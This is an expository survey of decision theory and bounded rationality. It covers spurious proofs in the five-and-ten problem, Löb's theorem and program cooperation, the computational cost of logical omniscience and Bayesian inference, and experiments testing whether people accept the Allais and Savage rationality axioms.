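A therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it is valid. The system can also prove that U pays 10 if A takes the $10. That doesn't contradict P, because the two conditionals about the $10 are both true if A doesn't take it. Searching for longer wouldn't help A, because it would only make A more certain to find the proof.

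### What the derivation assumes

Line 2 moves from "P has a proof" to "A acts on a proof". This step requires that the system has A's source code and that the search is long enough to find the proof. The order in which A searches doesn't matter, because every proof that can affect its choice leads it to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 only a default.

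A fairer program would look for a proof about each act and take the act with the higher proven payoff. The order in which it searches for proofs then matters. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) identifies two steps in the derivation for such a program that are not always justified. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies for acting.) Both steps go from "there is a proof" to "A will find that proof". For the second, A has to know that if there is a proof that the $10 would yield 0, its search will reach that proof before any proof that the $10 would yield something else. If such steps were always justified, A could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and the system would be inconsistent.

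Benson-Tilsen then studies programs that know their search order and have an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given sentence is provable. For each act, the program tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose A tests 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. If it were provable that A doesn't take the $10, every statement of the form "if A takes the $10, then..." would be provable, and A would record 0 for the $10. It would then compare 5 with 0 and take the $5. So if it is provable that A doesn't take the $10, A doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that A doesn't take the $10.

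The argument fails if 10 is the first value A tests for the $10. A proof that A doesn't take the $10 would then lead A to record 10 for that option and take it, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound system, one that proves only truths, cannot contain such a proof, so A takes the $10.

A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects to the step in which A proves that it will take the $5 if P is provable. If A stops at the first proof that ranks the two acts, it must also prove that it won't find a contrary proof earlier, and the post argues that it cannot. If A looks only for a proof of P, the step is correct, but the result is uninteresting because A can only take the $5 or run forever. One reply says that the problem is not specific to any algorithm and that a breakdown is not inevitable.

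The objection seems right about a fair program that doesn't know its search order, and it matches what Benson-Tilsen says about the two marked steps. It doesn't refute Demski and Garrabrant's example, because their program takes the $5 after *any* proof that ranks it higher, and takes the $10 if it finds no such proof. It also doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen's programs, which know their search order.

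Searching for short proofs first works in the simple case, where it is easy to prove what U really pays for each bill. It can fail in other cases. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that a spurious proof can be shorter than the natural one. Suppose U does a long calculation before it pays 10. The natural proof has to follow the calculation, but it can be ignored in the spurious proof, which concerns a case in which A never triggers it. If U paid 0 after the long calculation, A might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

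### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that A applies before it compares payoffs. If A finds a proof that it won't take some act, it immediately takes that act. People call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the proof system is sound, A never finds such a proof, because A would then take the act and make the conclusion false. The rule also removes the spurious proof that U pays 0 if A takes the $10. Since it is provable that U pays 10 if A takes the $10, the spurious proof would imply that A provably doesn't take the $10.

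In Benson-Tilsen's model, testing the highest possible payoff first for every act has the same effect, and no other search order guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a similar program, which proves lower bounds on the payoff of each act and takes the act with the highest bound. In the five-and-ten problem, the program can prove that taking the $10 yields at least $10, so the act it chooses must have a proven bound of at least $10. If the proof system is sound, that bound is true, so the program must take the $10.

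The drawback of Nesov's rule is that A can no longer prove in advance that it will reject any of its options. Levi thought that every option must be a serious possibility for a deliberating agent, and the rule imposes this requirement on A's proofs. Benson-Tilsen calls the strategy "crippling one's own self-knowledge" and leaves open whether a program that could edit its own code would delete the rule.

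The rule also works badly with other evidence about the choice. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose, so a brain scan can reveal its choice. The rule doesn't cover this evidence because it applies only to formal proofs. If the agent applied the rule to brain scans too, it would take the $5 whenever somebody showed it a scan revealing that it was about to take the $10.

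Benson-Tilsen's guarantee also requires that the system can prove what each act actually yields. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where it cannot. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 yields 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove that act 1 would yield 10. So if it took act 1, arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed only an inconsistent system can do. It is therefore provable that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0. The agent takes act 2, although arithmetic is presumably consistent and act 1 would have yielded 10. Nesov's rule doesn't help, because the misleading conditional doesn't depend on a proof that the agent rejects act 1.

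### Choosing at random now and then

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. If A is certain that it will take the $10, its credence that it will take the $5 is 0. The probability of any payoff given that it takes the $5 is then 0/0, which is undefined. This is hard to avoid under an ideal theory, because an agent that is certain of every logical truth and knows its own source code is also certain of what it will do.

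A little uncertainty makes the probabilities defined, but they may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that if it goes right, it will be insane and suffer for it. If it goes left only for that reason, its reasoning is flawed, even if left is the better path.

They then consider making the agent take each act with some small probability, at moments it cannot predict. Over many similar choices, it can learn what each act leads to. If A took the $5 at random once in a hundred choices, it would lose an average of 0.01 × $5 = 5 cents per choice. The average loss would be much larger if one of the acts were disastrous.

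An act can also have different consequences when the agent does it at random than when it does it as a result of its reasoning. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer cannot predict it or treats it as an anomaly. But if the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made it a habit, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire the agent.

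### Evaluating acts from outside

Someone watching A can easily see that it should take the $10 by imagining two programs in its place, one that always takes the $5 and one that always takes the $10, and comparing what U pays each. Benson-Tilsen notes that A could do the same if the payoff depended only on which act the program in its place performs. Löb's theorem then causes no trouble, because the proofs are not about A. A program that always takes the $10 does take it, so a conditional about what U pays when it does so cannot be true merely because its antecedent is false.

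To use this method, A needs to know which parts of the universe are A. Demski and Garrabrant say that anyone who can swap different agents into a problem has already done "most of the work" by dividing the universe into an agent and everything else. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might run a copy of A to make its prediction. If A imagines replacing only the program that chooses the boxes, the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If A imagines replacing the predictor's copy too, taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000. Evaluating acts from outside therefore solves the five-and-ten problem but does not settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Benson-Tilsen studies proofs about A itself partly because an agent might use them to recognise its own copies.

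### Programs with a limited search

Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. P might be provable only by a proof that A never reaches. Critch therefore proves a version for limited searches. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a program whose search limit is k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k,

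□ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Critch's full theorem replaces the limit k with any computable function of k that grows fast enough, and assumes that a proof that some proof exists isn't too much longer than the proof itself. The theorem works because writing down the number k takes only about log k characters. Applying a general proof about all these programs to one with a very large limit therefore takes only slightly more text, while the length of proof that the program can find grows much faster.

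The theorem seems to apply to Demski and Garrabrant's program if p(k) is the sentence P for the version with search limit k. If that version can find a proof of p(k), it takes the $5 and p(k) is true, as the theorem requires. So every version with a large enough limit takes the $5. A version with a very small limit takes the $10 only because its search ends before it finds the proof. The theorem doesn't specify how large the limit must be.

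Critch uses the theorem to show that programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. His program FairBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

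When two FairBots meet, both cooperate and get 2 if k is large enough. If p(k) is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", then a short enough proof of p(k) makes both cooperate, so p(k) is provable for large k. This is surprising because each search seems to depend on the other succeeding, so one would expect both to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already shown that idealised FairBots without search limits cooperate with each other. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 by defecting. The 2014 paper describes another program, PrudentBot, that defects in this case but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

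FairBot and the program in Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem both prove statements that are true because the programs act on the proofs. FairBot only needs to prove what its opponent will do, and never estimates what would happen if it made the other choice. The five-and-ten program compares the act it performs with one it doesn't, using a conditional that is true only because it doesn't perform the second act. The trouble therefore comes from how it evaluates acts it will not perform. A program built to follow a decision rule need not fail, since the program that compares proven lower limits takes the $10.

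Certainty about one's own choice can also be harmless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her view of the alternative is odd, but she still takes the $10. The program's view of taking the $10 is equally odd, and it never finds out that this view is wrong because it never takes the $10.

Benson-Tilsen's remedy has the strongest guarantee of these, but it depends on the oracle. No computer can implement the oracle, because no program can correctly decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is provable.

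## How much would the ideal rules require a finite agent to compute?

An agent with coherent credences would be certain of every tautology, so it would have much of that oracle built in. The ideal theory requires agents to be in this state but doesn't describe how to reach it.

### Logical omniscience

Coherence also constrains what an agent thinks about the consequences of its beliefs. Suppose P entails Q. Then "P and not Q" cannot be true, so it has credence 0. An agent's credence in P, written c(P), is the sum of its credences in the two ways P could be true:

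c(P) = c(P and Q) + c(P and not Q) = c(P and Q) + 0 ≤ c(Q)

An agent that is certain of P therefore has to be certain of everything P entails. Philosophers call this logical omniscience: certainty about every logical truth and belief in every consequence of what one believes. For example, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win. Nobody knows the answer, but a coherent agent that was certain of the rules would have a credence of either 0 or 1 that White can. (Uncertain premises are less demanding. Credences of 0.9 in each of two premises allow a credence as low as 0.8 in a conclusion that needs both.)

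The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost her more than the prize. In the same year, Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. Under these rules, a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one. Her credence that either of two propositions is true has to equal the sum of her credences in each only if she knows that they can't both be true. Hacking points out that she can know P, know that P implies Q, and still not know Q because she has never combined the two facts.

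Suppose she has no idea what the digit is. She offers a ticket for each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents each, and the winning ticket pays a dollar. Hacking's rules still require her ten prices to add up to a dollar, since she knows that exactly one ticket will win. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy the winning ticket and gain 90 cents for certain. But she can't tell which ticket that is, so the loss doesn't reveal a conflict among the things she knows.

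These rules are much easier to follow, and perhaps too easy. Someone who had never noticed that everyone over six feet tall is also over five feet tall could follow them and still be more confident that a man is over six feet tall than that he is over five. The rules leave open how much someone should try to find out. *Logical Induction* (2016), which also starts from the fact that finding inconsistencies takes time and effort, proposes a standard for how credences should improve as an agent finds proofs.

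### Cherniak's truth table

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) complained that philosophers of psychology had rather uncritically accepted highly idealised conceptions of rationality. His 1986 book of the same title contains a well-known calculation of what it would take just to check a set of beliefs for consistency.

One way to check whether beliefs are consistent is to draw up a truth table, which has a row for every combination of truth and falsity among the basic propositions. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Suppose somebody believes that it is raining in Leeds or York, that if it is raining in Leeds it is raining in York, and that it is not raining in York.

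| Rain in Leeds | Rain in York | "Leeds or York" | "If Leeds, then York" | "Not York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | True | False | True |
| No | Yes | True | True | False |
| No | No | False | True | True |

No row makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. The table has only four rows for two towns, but each additional town doubles the number. With 138 independent propositions, there are 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

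Cherniak imagines a machine that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe (about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds), it would check about 2 × 10⁴¹ rows, enough for 137 propositions but not for 138. Current estimates of the age of the universe are closer to 14 billion years, but even halving the time would lower the limit by only one proposition. A machine a million times faster could manage only about 20 more.

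The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives a version with 140 beliefs and says that there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² pairs of beliefs to check. That figure is the number of rows in the truth table, 2¹⁴⁰. There are only 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could check, but checking pairs can miss a conflict. In the example above, any two of the three beliefs are true together in some row, but no row makes all three true.

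### Slow methods and hard problems

A truth table is only one way to check whether beliefs are consistent. The person with beliefs about Leeds and York can find the inconsistency without one, by reasoning that there is no rain in York, so there is none in Leeds, so it cannot be raining in either. Cherniak's calculation shows that truth tables are hopeless for 138 propositions, but another method might be better.

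Checking whether two 400-digit numbers have a common factor by trying every possible divisor would take far longer than Cherniak's machine has. A faster method, Euclid's algorithm, divides one number by the other, then divides the second by the remainder, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, it needs at most about five divisions per digit, so around 2,000 here. No comparably fast method is known for finding the factors of a single 400-digit number.

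To compare problems rather than methods, computer scientists look at the worst case. For each input size n, they count the steps a method takes on the input that requires the most steps. If this count grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the method runs in polynomial time, which is the usual criterion for being feasible in practice. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. The truth-table method does not run in polynomial time because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

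Finding a truth-table row that makes all the beliefs true may take a very long time, but checking a given row is quick. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way form the class NP, which includes many scheduling and route-planning problems. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently began studying such problems in the early 1970s. Cook (1971) showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that a fast method for recognising tautologies would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A fast consistency checker would also give one, because a set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when the denial of their conjunction is a tautology.

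A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. In a 1956 letter, Kurt Gödel speculated that a manageable amount of computation might settle a broad range of mathematical conjectures. Most computer scientists now believe that P and NP differ, and the hardness results below assume this or something similar.

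If P and NP are different, every method for checking consistency is slow or wrong on some inputs, but a method may still work well on the inputs people meet in practice. If each of 138 beliefs says that it is raining in a different town, anyone can see that they are consistent. If every belief has the form "if it rains here, it rains there", a fast method always works. Programs called SAT solvers regularly handle practical problems with many thousands of propositions. The result also concerns how running time grows with the number of beliefs, so it doesn't specify the number at which checking becomes impractical. Nor does it rule out a fast program that is sometimes right, such as one that always prints "consistent".

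Worst cases still matter here because the ideal theory makes no exception for difficult subjects. An agent can conform to expected utility theory without calculating anything, as the walker does when she takes her umbrella out of habit. But hardness results apply to every procedure a computer could carry out. An agent whose habits always produced the best act would therefore have a fast method for the hard problem.

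### The cost of being uncertain

Coherence alone can require little computation. Suppose an agent is certain that it isn't raining in any of the 138 towns. It can quickly work out whether any compound sentence about rain in those towns is true on that assumption, and assign it a credence of 1 or 0. Its credences obey all the axioms because they agree with a single row of the truth table. But this agent is dogmatic, and coherence becomes hard to compute when an agent wants its credences to reflect uncertainty.

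Suppose it treats the 138 propositions like tosses of fair coins. Every row then has a credence of 1/2¹³⁸, and the agent's credence in a compound sentence is

c(S) = (number of rows in which S is true) / 2¹³⁸

This is above 0 exactly when S is consistent. An agent that could always calculate such credences quickly could therefore check consistency quickly.

Gregory Cooper used this kind of connection in a proof, published in 1990, that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A belief network is a diagram in which an arrow from one proposition to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the first. For instance, arrows might run from a disease to its symptoms. If each of 138 propositions depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 138 × 8 = 1,104 probabilities, instead of one for every row. A network can therefore be small enough to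 write down even when the credences it implies would take far too long to calculate.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) reports that inference is NP-hard in "multiply connected" networks, roughly those in which more than one path links some of the propositions. For example, two diseases that share two symptoms are linked by two paths, one through each symptom. Efficient methods exist for many other networks, but Horvitz says that complex fields like medicine often need multiply connected ones.

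Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding even an approximate credence is NP-hard in general. Always answering 0.5 requires no computation and is never off by more than 0.5. But if P and NP are different, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error that is smaller than 0.5 by a fixed margin.

To see why, suppose that an agent has such a method and wants to find a row in which S is true. It can proceed one proposition at a time:

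1. It estimates the probability that the first proposition is true, given that S is true.
2. If the estimate is at least 0.5, it marks the proposition as true, and otherwise as false. If S is consistent, some row that makes S true agrees with this mark, because the estimate can't confuse a probability of 0 with a probability of 1.
3. It adds the mark to what it takes as given and goes on to the next proposition.

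After 138 estimates the agent has a complete row and can check whether it makes S true. If it doesn't, no row does. The estimates have to be conditional on S, which makes them hard to get by simulation. An agent can estimate how likely rain is in a given town by drawing 10,000 rows at random, but if S is true in only one row out of 3.5 × 10⁴¹, the agent will almost certainly never draw that row.

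### From credences to choices

An agent might not need good credences if it could choose well without them. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies how hard it is to choose well after receiving evidence. The agent has a short, fixed list of acts, states of the world and utilities, and knows how the evidence came about. In one of Liu's examples, a drug regulator understands the design of a trial and the laboratory's procedures, but has to work out how likely each result would be if the drug were safe and if it were dangerous.

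Suppose approving the drug is worth 10 if it is safe and 1 if it is dangerous, while rejecting it is worth 5 either way. If p is the probability that it is safe, the expected value of approval is 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p. She ought to approve it if p is above 4/9. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method can always find the best act in such a problem, whatever process produced the evidence. The only exception is when one act is best in every state, so the evidence doesn't matter.

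The proof describes a process with only two possible results. One of them moves p just above or just below the boundary, depending on whether some formula is true in more than half the rows of its truth table. Choosing correctly after that result would therefore answer the question about the formula. Such questions belong to a class called PP, and the theorem assumes that P and PP are different.

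The regulator could settle for less than the best by rejecting every drug. She would then get 5 when the best act would have been worth at most 10, so she is guaranteed at least half of the best expected utility whatever the trial shows. Liu proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger share after every possible result, assuming that P and NP are different. As with Dagum and Luby's result, a fast method can guarantee no more than she could guarantee by ignoring the evidence.

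Performing well on average is a weaker requirement, but under similar assumptions it is still intractable in general. It becomes feasible if the process has a limited number of possible results. The regulator can then simulate the trial many times for a safe drug and for a dangerous one, count how often each produces the result she saw, and choose accordingly. With high confidence, this gets her as close as she likes to the best average performance, though not exactly to it.

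These theorems cover every process that anyone could describe, including very contrived ones. If their assumptions are true, no single fast method can turn every description of a process into a good decision. A regulator who deals with one type of trial may still know a shortcut that works for it.

A large number of options can also make a choice difficult. According to Liu, Camara (2022) studies choices that combine many smaller ones. Thirty yes-or-no decisions, for example, have over a billion possible combinations. If the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, the agent can make each decision separately. But if the parts interact, as when the value of a coat depends on the holiday destination, the choice may be intractable. The regulator has only two acts to choose between, so the whole difficulty lies in interpreting the evidence.

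### Impossible for any computer, or only for this agent

No computer, however fast, can do everything that logical omniscience requires. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) proves that no program can calculate the credences of a certain kind of logically omniscient agent. If an agent gave a credence of 1 to all logical truths and nothing else, a program that could calculate its credences could also determine whether any sentence was a logical truth. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every sentence containing "all" and "some".

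A short diagonal argument, the type of proof that Turing used, establishes a similar limit on prediction. Suppose a program called Predictor reads the code of any agent that is choosing between red and white wine, and always prints a prediction. Somebody can then write an agent called Contrary, which works as follows:

1. It runs a copy of Predictor on Contrary's own code. (A standard technique lets a program obtain its own code.)
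2. If Predictor prints "red", it chooses white.
3. If Predictor prints "white", it chooses red.

Whatever Predictor prints about Contrary is wrong, so no program can correctly predict every agent. A logically omniscient agent that knew every program's code would be certain of what each program would do. That agent could not itself be a program, because it could then serve as Predictor and would be wrong about Contrary.

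A different program could predict Contrary by running it and seeing what it chooses, although somebody could then write a new agent to defeat that program. Contrary also has to finish running Predictor before it chooses, so it cannot carry out its plan if Predictor needs an hour and the waiter wants the order in five minutes.

The hardness results concern tasks that a computer can complete but, on the usual assumptions, not always in a reasonable time. Given enough time, Cherniak's machine would reach the last row of its table, and an agent could calculate any credence in a belief network exactly.

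Much smaller tasks may also be too much for a particular agent on a particular occasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later work that puts the number closer to four. A truth table for just four propositions has 16 rows. Pencil and paper would remove this limit, but would help little with a table of 2¹³⁸ rows and not at all with the problem that Church and Turing studied.

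Horvitz is mainly concerned with limits of time, as when a doctor has to treat a patient before the analysis is complete. Suppose that an exact analysis takes six minutes and leads to a treatment worth 100, a rule of thumb takes one minute and leads to a treatment worth 90, and every minute of delay reduces the treatment's value by 5. The exact analysis yields 100 − 30 = 70 and the rule of thumb 90 − 5 = 85, so the doctor does better with the rule of thumb even though the exact analysis is feasible. Whether any of these limits excuses an agent that falls short of the ideal is a separate question.

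### Small worlds

Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that nobody could apply his version of expected utility theory to everything at once. Taken to its extreme, the maxim "look before you leap" would require people to choose a fully detailed plan for the rest of their lives after considering every way the world might be. Savage thought this absurd, and said that even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way. He therefore restricted the theory to what he called small worlds, simplified descriptions that include only a few of the distinctions that matter to a decision.

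The umbrella decision takes place in a small world with two states, rain and no rain. Taking the umbrella was worth 5 and leaving it was worth 4, so the walker ought to take it. But suppose half of all rain comes with a wind that would break the umbrella and leave her soaked, with a utility of 0. There are now three states:

| | Rain and wind (0.3) | Rain, no wind (0.3) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
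|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

In the larger world she ought to leave the umbrella at home. She could have reached the same answer in the smaller world by valuing taking the umbrella in the rain at 2.5, the average of 0 and 5, since 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.5. Savage saw that the outcomes in a small world are gambles of this kind, whose results depend on everything the description leaves out. But to find the right average, she has to think about the wind, which she left out to avoid that work.

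Coherence within a small world doesn't show that she has chosen the right one. Her credences in rain and no rain added up to 1 whether or not she thought of the wind. Savage asked when the conclusions from a small world would agree with those from a larger one, but he found it hard to explain how people choose small worlds or what justifies the choice. Horvitz similarly points out that the axioms of probability and utility don't determine which propositions a reasoning system should include or in how much detail, and in practice engineers often ask experts in the field to list what is relevant.

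Small worlds can also conflict. The walker might have a credence of 0.6 in rain when she thinks about her umbrella and 0.4 when she plans an afternoon picnic in the same park. Each set of credences is coherent on its own, but a bookmaker who dealt with her on both occasions could buy a ticket on rain from her at 40 cents and sell it back to her at 60. To rule this out, she would have to compare all her small worlds, and the more she compares, the closer she comes to the single large world that Savage thought nobody could handle.

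## Do people accept the rules of rationality that they break?

The walker may never notice that she uses one credence in rain when deciding about the umbrella and another when deciding about the picnic. If a friend points it out, she might correct one of them, which would suggest that she accepted the rule but had failed to follow it. Or she might say that she sees nothing wrong with having both. Her earlier behaviour would be the same in either case, so psychologists and economists have run experiments in which people see a rule, learn that they have broken it, and can then change their minds. Many of these experiments use a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952.

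### The Allais choices

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original payoffs, in millions of francs. The first choice is between A and B:

- **A.** 100 for certain.
- **B.** A 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between C and D:

- **C.** An 11% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing.
- **D.** A 10% chance of 500, and otherwise nothing.

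Many people choose A and D. Each choice seems sensible on its own, but no assignment of utilities makes both of them maximise expected utility. Write u(100) for the utility of 100 million francs, and so on. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Someone who prefers D to C must have

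0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which is the opposite of the earlier result. The pairs A and C, or B and D, cause no such trouble.

Leonard Savage chose A and D himself when Allais put such a question to him. He then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". His reason is easiest to see if we treat the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets.

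| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Savage thought they should therefore make no difference to either choice. Without them, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. This is the reasoning behind the independence axiom.

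For Allais, those tickets do matter, because under A they make the fortune certain. A prudent person may refuse to risk a certain fortune for a larger one, yet accept the same extra risk when she will probably get nothing anyway. Mongin argues that Allais was writing about the "rational man", not the "real man", and claimed that expected utility theory is wrong as a norm. Economists later used his example mainly as evidence that the theory describes people badly.

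A defender of the theory can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was unlikely to succeed. The two outcomes then have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. But if people may redescribe outcomes whenever they like, the theory again rules out no choices, as it did when an observer inferred the utilities from the same choice being judged.

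### Arguing with the subjects

Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) ran an early test of whether people would side with Savage or with Allais. He gave 38 business executives problems on which people tend to break the rules of rationality, discussed their answers with them, and let them change their choices. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite the study as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. They also note weaknesses in such early work, which used small samples, offered little or no money, and let the experimenter guide the discussion. Some executives may therefore have agreed with MacCrimmon out of politeness.

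In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. Their 29 subjects answered a version of Allais's problem for imaginary money. They then read an argument for the answers they had not given and chose again. Few changed their answers, and the most common pattern was still to violate the axiom.

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 of them broke Savage's principle, split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse (B and C in the example above). After reading an argument for Savage's position, 32 of the 60 switched to answers that fit the principle. The other 87 read an argument for Allais's position, and 33 of them switched to answers that broke it. The number of violations therefore rose only from 60 to 61, but 50 of the 61 now followed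 the Allais pattern.

The reverse pattern has no obvious rationale, and most people gave it up after thinking about it, so it looks like a mistake. The Allais pattern is different because people found a reason for it persuasive. But each subject read only the argument against her own answers. If she would have followed whichever argument she read last, she has not clearly accepted either principle.

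### Choosing the rule before the gamble

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the rules first. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it once she understood the rule and what it implies for her choices. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. They decided whether the experimenters should apply the rule on their behalf or leave the choice to them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose red over blue and blue over green would automatically get red rather than green.
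2. They made 33 choices among gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the questions from earlier experiments, and picked them to produce as many violations as possible.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had asked for and the gambles they had chosen. They could change the gambles, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

One randomly selected decision determined each person's payment, so it was in their interest to take every stage seriously.

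Three of the six rules are familiar: transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance. The irrelevant alternatives rule requires that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Branch independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when the part they share is replaced. A and D break this rule most directly. Consistency requires giving the same answer each time the same question is asked.

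| Rule | Asked for the rule | Of these, broke it at least once | Conflicts resolved by changing gambles | Conflicts resolved by giving up the rule | Conflicts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
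| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

(The remaining conflicts ended in some other way, for example with new gambles that still broke the rule. The rates of violation are not a ranking of the rules, because some rules had more questions than others, or harder ones.)

People who asked for a rule were no better at following it than people who preferred to choose for themselves. They broke it in 30% of the cases where they could have, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Milton Friedman and Savage suggested in 1952 that the appeal of the axioms was some evidence that people obey them, since nobody would deliberately break a rule they found compelling. The experiment shows that this doesn't follow, because people can find a rule compelling and still break it without meaning to.

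In the 468 conflicts across all six rules, subjects changed their gambles 47% of the time and gave up the rule 13% of the time. In Levi's terms, many people seem to have had a commitment that their performance did not match, and it affected what they did only when somebody pointed out the mismatch.

Subjects left 37% of the conflicts unresolved, which is harder to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some were tired. In a version where turning down a rule cost a dollar, people asked for more rules and so had more conflicts to resolve. They left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved, but 65% of their last ones.

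### Could the wording explain the endorsements?

Subjects may approve of a rule because they think the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C rather than A". On average, only 11% of subjects asked for one of these. So they weren't agreeing to every rule they were offered, or picking rules just to avoid the effort of choosing.

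People's preference for a sensible rule over an absurd one doesn't by itself show that they treat violations of the sensible rule as mistakes. If they do, they should also be more willing to change their gambles to fit the sensible rule than to fit the absurd one. A follow-up with 500 people online, which tested only independence, found no such difference. People who had broken independence changed their gambles to fit it in 31% of conflicts, the same rate at which people who had asked for its opposite changed their gambles to fit the opposite rule.

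Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, so that people with many violations did not count for more. Subjects were reliably more willing to revise towards the real rule than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The lack of a reliable difference for consistency may be weak evidence about how people see their violations of it. Subjects changed their gambles in 79% of the conflicts with consistency, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite.

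They also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. Of these, 78% asked for the rule but 51% asked for its opposite, so at least 29% asked for both, which suggests a good deal of confusion or inattention. People who had broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. The effect is real, but it seems to be much smaller among people who are paying less attention.

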